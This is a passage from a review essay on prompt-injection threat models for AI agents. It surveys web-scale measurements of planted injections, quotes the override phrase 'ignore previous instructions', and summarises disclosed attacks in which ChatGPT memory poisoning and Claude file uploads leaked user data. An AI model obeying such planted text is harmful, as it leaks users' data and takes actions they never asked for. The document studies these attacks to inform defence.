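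The main theorem covers an agent that permanently loses every tool an injection could use by the time it first reads outside text. Such an agent is secure if each injection makes a single call and the attacker can see the content and order of messages but not their timing. Removing the tools later may not be enough. For example, an assistant that reads a stranger's email, looks up a secret and only then loses its ability to send messages can leak the secret before losing that ability. The proof-checking program Isabelle verified the definitions and theorems, along with verdicts on 25 small example agents.

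These guarantees apply only to agents whose plan is fixed before they read anything from outside. The paper excludes agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, as browser and coding agents generally do. It also excludes poisoned tools, multi-agent systems and attacks that cause harm without leaking anything, such as the one that got Gemini to open a window. A monitor that refuses every action would count as secure, so usefulness has to be tested separately.

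### Injections on the public web

The threat models described so far concern what an attacker could do. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) looked for injections that people have already put on the web. It searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". Most of the pages came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Removing tutorials, news articles and other pages that merely quoted such phrases reduced the 31,206 matches to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

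Injections of this kind are rare, appearing on about eight pages per million in the Common Crawl sample. Site operators placed most of them, with 78.4% in the site's own content, 20.1% in content hosted on a third-party platform and 1.4% in user interactions.

The table shows the apparent aims of the injections. The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several aims.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Share | Sites |
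|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 57.8% | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 26.6% | 1,795 |
| Exposing AI visitors, for example by asking for a telltale word | 3,096 | 20.1% | 245 |
| Overriding instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17.1% | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 | 9.9% | 139 |
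| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Of the 79 threat papers in Shahriar and colleagues' survey that state the attacker's objective, 65.8% include an unauthorised action and 46.8% include data theft, but only 17.7% include denial of service.

Many of these site owners would not consider themselves attackers. Threat models for prompt injection usually treat the agent's user as honest and whoever planted the text as hostile. On these sites, the user may be copying material without permission, and the site owner may be trying to stop them. A filter that removes every injection would protect unwanted scrapers as well as ordinary readers' assistants.

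The injections were mostly crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and the most common was a request for random numbers. Site owners had made 87% of the injections invisible to human visitors. About half were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. An agent that reads only the page's text would not receive them.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the page, which they presented in four formats. The models obeyed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models obeyed 8.0% of the time when they received plain text, and closed commercial models obeyed 0.6% of the time overall. Some of the rates were low because pages were too long for the model to process. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show how often an injection would make an agent do something harmful.

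Few site owners seem to have responded to this lack of success. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. Many site owners use simple text that mostly fails, perhaps because adding it takes almost no effort and they never see the result. The phishers whom Apruzzese and colleagues studied also used simple tricks, but perhaps because those tricks still worked.

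Google searched Common Crawl in a similar way and published the results in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. It looked for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether the text was a real injection, and had people check the results. It also found pranks, self-promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few injections tried to steal data or delete the files on a visitor's computer, but they looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google found no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

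Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It didn't publish the counts, so the increase could represent many new injections or only a few. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents can do more and criminals automate their work.

### What a search for phrases misses

Both searches could find only text that resembled known attacks. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task, but many of their search phrases were commands to do that. The false refund claims and invented quality measures described earlier contain no such command, so these searches would probably have missed them. Nonsense strings produced by a gradient search would also be hard to find this way.

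Common Crawl contains little social media and no pages behind a login. A site can also show its injection only to AI visitors. Neither search covered emails, calendar invitations or shared files, the channels researchers used in most demonstrations against office assistants. An attacker targeting a particular victim has little reason to publish the injection where a crawler will find it.

Security companies can use their own monitoring data to look for less obvious attacks. VPN Central's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical* reports that Unit 42 had documented 22 distinct techniques on live websites by March 2026. According to Khodayari and colleagues, some of those injections were obfuscated or changed dynamically. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden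 text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Someone who hides such text is much closer to the attacker in research papers than a site owner who asks for random numbers.

Such reports show that people have tried these attacks, but a count of techniques doesn't show how many victims there were. The companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to publicise unusual cases, but they can't report attacks that nobody notices. These biases work in opposite directions, and there is no good basis for estimating which is larger.

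### What criminals build and buy

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing prompt injection tools to use against AI agents. Such a tool would let a buyer attack an agent without knowing how to write the injected text, though its existence doesn't show that it works.

Most reports of criminal tools, however, concern attacks that use AI against ordinary targets. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes one financially motivated attacker who used a team of agents. Drawing on an account by the security company Halcyon, Muncaster (2026) reports in *Infosecurity Europe* a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web. These reports contain little about how to hijack an agent, but they suggest that an attacker who needs many attempts no longer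 has to make each one by hand.

The attacker may not have to pay for the attempts either. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. The tool ran on stolen keys to AI services, so the keys' owners get the bill. A provider that traces the activity and closes the account also cuts off the victim, while the attacker can switch to another key. Bitsight also measured a 67% increase in chatter about AI agents, which is weaker evidence because people can talk about a tool without using it.

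Some attackers want control of the model itself. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over models left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The attacker needs no clever prompt because the models are already open to strangers. Threat models that cover only attempts to change a model's answers leave out this attacker. In Zhou and colleagues' review, availability and cost made up only 13.3% of research effort, even when combined with accountability and whether customers get the model they pay for.

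### Where papers assume too much, and too little

The table compares common assumptions in research papers with the evidence from outside the laboratory.

| Common assumption | What observers have found | The assumed attacker has |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker studies the defence and adapts to it | Web injections mostly reuse a few fixed templates | More than observed |
| The attacker knows the user's task or sees the agent's replies | Most web injections are written for any AI visitor | More than observed |
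| The attacker can write only a comment, a review or one field | Most web injections are in the site's own content | Less than observed |
| The attacker gets one attempt | Many injections stay online for a year or longer | Less than observed |
| The tool's publisher is trustworthy | Criminals have published hundreds of malicious skills | Less than observed |
| The attacker pays for their own queries | Criminals run tools on stolen keys | Less than observed |

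The assumptions in the top two rows may still be right for attacks that the web searches could not detect. Zenity's researchers rehearsed their attack and adapted the calendar invitation as they went, and a criminal who did the same would leave nothing in Common Crawl. Developers of an assistant that can send money or private files therefore have good reason to test it against an adaptive attacker. For a program that only summarises public pages, the 54 common templates are an easy and realistic first test.

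Papers that limit the attacker to part of a page often have a good reason. WASP points out that someone who controls a whole shopping site can steal card numbers without hijacking an agent. But that reasoning applies to theft, and most of the site owners in Khodayari and colleagues' sample wanted to disrupt AI visitors, protect their material or promote something. These owners can use every part of the page, including the headers and hidden fields that a commenter can't reach.

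An injection that stays online, like one emailed to many assistants, also has more chances to succeed than a benchmark allows for. At a success rate of 0.6%, 1,000 visits would produce about six successes, though that rate comes from a summarising test, and some agents would never read the part of the page that contains the injection.

Assumptions fall short of observed attacks most clearly when the attacker publishes tools. Luo and colleagues found no studies of a supply-chain attacker on research agents, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* excludes tool poisoning, and Microsoft rejected a report about its AutoGen framework because it treats MCP servers as trusted. Yet researchers had confirmed hundreds of malicious skills in public registries by March 2026. In July, the security company ESET reported a large rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets, according to Palmer's *Cybercriminals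 Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (2026).

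## How the assumed attacker steers research

Researchers may leave an attacker, such as a tool's publisher, out of a threat model because they think the attack is unlikely, but the effort needed to simulate it matters too. A researcher who has access to a model and a program that scores its replies can simulate a hostile user, but simulating a hostile agent inside a company's system requires building the system first.

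An assumed attacker chosen because it is easy to simulate can then spread from paper to paper. Once someone builds a benchmark around it, others use the benchmark because it saves work and makes results comparable, and each new paper makes that attacker look more standard. Eventually, researchers can justify a threat model by saying that it matches earlier work, as in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*.

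### Crowded channels and empty ones

Shahriar and colleagues could identify the channel of attack in 74 of the papers they surveyed. In 42 of these (56.8%), the attack came through the user's message or the system prompt. Some papers used several channels.

| Channel | Papers that attack it | Benchmark papers that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| User's message or system prompt | 42 | 9 (user's message only) |
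| Tool results | 24 | 14 |
| Messages between agents | 5 | 0 |
| The agent's review of its own output | 0 | 0 |

Another 20 papers studied attacks on what the agent observes, such as a web page or screenshot, and 17 studied attacks on retrieved documents. Only one of the 25 benchmark papers covered memory.

The user's message and the system prompt are the most studied attack channels. Shahriar and colleagues think this probably reflects "methodological convenience", since testing these channels requires no tools, stored memory or second agent. Researchers who choose a less studied channel have more to build and fewer results to compare with their own. He, Lin and colleagues, who intercepted messages between agents, found no existing benchmark for such attacks. Researchers studying memory poisoning have had to write their own tests, because a benchmark that clears the agent's context between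 tasks can't detect it.

Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, found a similar concentration in 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About 66% were mainly about what an agent takes in, such as prompt injections or jailbreaks. Only four papers (4.7%) were mainly about what it does, such as misusing a tool or running an attacker's code. The gap is partly due to classification, because the reviewers recorded one primary vulnerability per paper, and an injection that ends in a misused tool would probably count only as an injection.

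They also scored the papers' quality from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.1 for the clarity of the threat model but 2.9 for real-world applicability. Researchers were evidently better at describing attackers than at choosing ones that matter in practice.

### Do benchmarks cause the crowding?

The counts show that research is concentrated on a few channels, but they don't show that the attackers built into benchmarks caused this. Anyone can type into a chatbot, and researchers were attacking chatbots before agents became common, so the user's message might be the most studied channel even if nobody had written a benchmark. The table's columns also overlap because the surveyed papers include the benchmark papers, so a new benchmark for tool results can add one to both columns.

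If benchmarks influence research on agents, most of that influence comes from a few of them. Of the 124 benchmarks and datasets in Shahriar and colleagues' survey, 93 appeared in only one paper. Only four of the other 31 were built specifically for agent security: AgentDojo, InjecAgent, BrowserART and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful requests. The rest measured general ability or the safety of chatbots. Researchers studying attacks through the user's message could reuse the chatbot safety tests, which may be why there are fewer new benchmarks for this channel than for tool results.

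A stronger test would compare the number of papers on a channel before and after the release of a benchmark for it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) comes close to this. It sorts 116 papers by the part of the system they concern and how long the threat takes to act. A second search, covering May 2025 to April 2026, doubled the number of papers on memory attacks that carry over between sessions, from three to six, and on fast-acting attacks through outside tools and suppliers, from four to eight. The latter increase came largely from work on MCP.

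MCP was spreading before these papers appeared, and Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning before MCPTox measured it. A popular new product can therefore draw researchers to an attack channel that has no benchmark yet.

The same survey found little work on slow-acting threats involving groups of agents, outside suppliers or the governance of agents. These threats account for nine of Chu's 144 classifications (6.3%). They occupy six of the 28 cells in Chu's grid, so an even spread would have put about 31 classifications there, though there is no particular reason to expect an even spread.

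Chu's method affects this figure in both directions. Chu classified the papers alone and put ambiguous ones in the lower layer and the faster-acting category, which moves papers out of the neglected area. But Chu also included 26 recent papers despite their few citations, because they addressed thinly covered topics. The search left out most security-conference talks and company reports, which provide much of the evidence on multi-agent products. The share stayed below 9% when Chu changed the classifications as a check.

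Chu found no benchmark for threats that persist across sessions. MemoryDojo has since begun to fill that gap by testing text that an attacker plants in one session to affect later ones.

### How many attacks for each defence?

Another way to look for an imbalance is to compare the amount of research on attacks and defences. Hossain and colleagues counted 3.9 attack papers for every defence paper. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) found a smaller gap among the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy, with 644 on attacks and 518 on defences after removing duplicates. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of 98 sources on agents, counts techniques instead of papers and lists 284 attacks and 452 safeguards.

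| Source | What it counts | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Papers on agent security | 3.9 |
| Zhang | Papers cited in 16 reviews | 1.24 |
| Zhang | The same, security venues only | 2.10 |
| Zhang | The same, AI venues only | 1.12 |
| *Agents of Chaos* | Individual techniques | 0.63 |

One likely reason for the gap between 3.9 and 1.24 is that Hossain and colleagues looked only at agents, while Zhang's reviews include older topics, such as adversarial examples, for which researchers have had longer to develop defences.

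Zhang's result also depends heavily on which reviews were included. Suya and colleagues' review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers. A review of certified robustness, which covers defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Across all 16 reviews, with duplicates included, there are 1.40 attack papers per defence paper. Leaving out only the black-box review lowers this ratio to 1.10, and leaving out only the certified-robustness review raises it to 1.92.

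Zhang suggests that security conferences favour attack papers, and all four leading ones have more attacks than defences in the sample. The general machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have slightly more defences. But the computer-vision conference CVPR, which Zhang counts as an AI venue, has 4.64 attack papers per defence paper, so the balance depends on a conference's subject as well as its type.

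The last row shows that proposed defences are not scarce, since a single paper can propose several. Far fewer have been tested. *Agents of Chaos* found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of these links (42.1%) had been directly assessed, and only 32 of those showed strong coverage.

No particular ratio of attacks to defences would be correct, because they do not come in matching pairs. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences in one paper, and one well-placed restriction on an agent can stop many kinds of attack.

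### Easy tests for attacks

Zhang's main complaint is that researchers judge attacks and defences by different standards. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models and datasets, and against adaptive attackers, without making the system much worse.

Zhang gives an example from federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by sending updates instead of their data. Some attacks reconstruct the data from an update, and they often work best when the update comes from a single training example. A researcher presenting such an attack can choose that easy case and truthfully report that the attack is possible, while a defender also has to protect updates computed from more examples.

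Fixing a flaw can also cost much more than demonstrating it. Researchers can use fairly accessible laboratory equipment to extract a neural network from physical measurements of the hardware it runs on, but a proper defence may require new hardware. Companies that develop such defences may keep them secret, so counts of published papers probably understate the work done on defence.

However, defence papers, including most of those that introduced the defences Nasr and colleagues broke, have also used easy tests. The stricter standard that Zhang describes is often applied only after publication, when someone else writes the attack paper.

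Zhang also considers the reply that a young field has to find out how its systems fail before it can protect them. Defences built too early may address the wrong threat and give users false confidence. Attack research can also show that a feared attack is weaker than people thought, as some work on federated learning has done.

Zhang accepts this for some topics but points out that researchers have studied adversarial examples and model theft for years. If the imbalance existed only because the field was young, it should have shrunk as the field grew, but the lead of attack papers widened between 2017 and 2022. The gap narrows after that, though reviews have had little time to cite recent work.

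For agents, the case for more attack research is stronger on some channels than on others. Shahriar and colleagues' survey includes only five papers on messages between agents, so another attack there could reveal something new. Another jailbreak typed into the user's message is harder to justify on those grounds. More defence papers might not help much either, if the obstacle is making defences usable. In tests on refund disputes and similar tasks, for example, agents using CaMeL failed at most of their ordinary work.

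### Effort spent on attackers who did not come

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, raise the possibility that researchers have focused on the wrong attackers. By their count, the 2013 paper that started the work on adversarial examples had more than 18,000 citations, over 7,700 of them in work on such examples in image classification. Yet they knew of no documented case of a malicious actor using gradient-based examples to cause harm in a deployed system. Apruzzese and colleagues had likewise found only simple tricks.

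Their other example is phishing emails written by language models, where AI is the attacker's tool instead of the target. Several studies had shown that models write such emails well, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another group that tracks phishing recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishers.

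Researchers who tested how convincingly models write scam emails may have tested the wrong skill. According to one theory, scammers deliberately write implausible emails so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a model that writes more convincing emails would be of little use to scammers.

The phishing figures date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about more recent attackers who use AI. In January 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda allowed that criminals might adopt AI gradually. Chu has since cited Anthropic's disclosure of an espionage campaign orchestrated by AI, and by 2026 at least one criminal had used a team of AI agents to steal credentials.

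Lukošiūtė and Swanda's point about adversarial examples has held up better, but the research had uses besides stopping criminals who attack image classifiers. Zou and colleagues' 2023 search for jailbreaks grew out of similar gradient methods, and the adaptive tests now used on agents follow a practice Athalye and colleagues urged on researchers studying images. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that curiosity is a good reason to do research. They criticize people who claim to be reducing real risks but don't check whether anyone is likely to carry out the attack.

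*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) compared AI security research with 320 publicly reported incidents involving AI companies. A quarter of the AI security papers at four leading conferences from 2020 to 2024 were about stealing models or reconstructing their training data. But model theft and adversarial examples together accounted for less than 10% of the incidents, while toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47%. The incidents come from a public database that relies on news reports, so it is much more likely to include embarrassing AI answers than unnoticed thefts.

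### Which attackers vendors pay to hear about

A company's bug-bounty programme pays outsiders who report security flaws, and its scope rules list which flaws qualify. These rules contain a threat model, since they specify which attackers the company considers itself responsible for defending against. They could steer research as benchmarks do, because a researcher who wants a reward or a fix has reason to study an attacker the rules cover.

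Piao and colleagues read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no way to report a flaw to 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. For each type of problem, the table shows how often the policies that named it accepted or excluded it.

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model theft | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
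| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors most readily accepted problems described by their consequences, such as access to someone else's data. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and may be impossible to prevent fully. The first reason fits a chatbot that shows a rude answer to the person who asked for it, but fits less well when the same user can have an agent send fraudulent emails to other people. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate flaws it can fix directly.

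Vendors don't always ignore the problems they exclude. Eight offered another way to report AI issues, without a reward. The programming assistant Cursor has fixed prompt-injection flaws even though its policy does not mention AI. Vendors also don't generally pay less for AI flaws. Of the 33 programmes that published rewards for them, 20 used their ordinary rates, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws and four paid less.

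Vendors' scope rules can't explain the early choice of research topics, because they mostly came later. Researchers published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly said it accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Scope rules may still reinforce a choice that researchers have already made. Piao and colleagues did not measure this effect, and they leave the question of how different policies affect reporting to future studies.

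### Reports that vendors turned away

A vendor's decision about scope can affect what a researcher does next. In May 2024 a researcher told OpenAI that planted text could put false memories into ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024). The researcher returned in June with a complete demonstration in which the planted memory kept sending out the user's data in later chats. OpenAI fixed the flaw in September.

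Anthropic made a similar decision in October 2025. Johann Rehberger had shown that a document could make Claude upload a user's private data to an attacker's Anthropic account. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic closed his 25 October report as a model safety issue rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger then published the attack. By 30 October, Anthropic had confirmed that such reports were in scope and that it should not have closed this one. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* (2025) attributes the closure to a "process hiccup".

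In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed that the weakness extended to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, and said that Anthropic had acknowledged the original flaw without fixing it. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork could by default send data only to approved addresses. These included Anthropic's own address, where an attacker can also have an account.

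In the ChatGPT case, the fix came only after the researcher demonstrated theft, and in the Claude case, Anthropic changed its decision only after publication. Researchers may conclude from this that they should turn every injection into a data leak, which would favour one kind of harm over others. But these cases are known because someone wrote about them. Reports that vendors closed and researchers then abandoned leave no public record, so nobody can say how common they are.

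Anthropic relied on its threat model more openly in a case that became public in February 2026. The security company LayerX had found that a Google Calendar event could lead Claude to run an attacker's code on the computer of a user who had installed certain Claude Desktop Extensions. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. The OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026) records it as an unfixed hazard.

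Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw because it "falls outside our current threat model". The company described the feature as a tool for local development. Microsoft's rejection of the AutoGen report was similar, but that attacker at least had to control a server the user had connected. In LayerX's demonstration of the Claude flaw, the user had chosen the extensions, and the attacker only had to get an event into the user's calendar.
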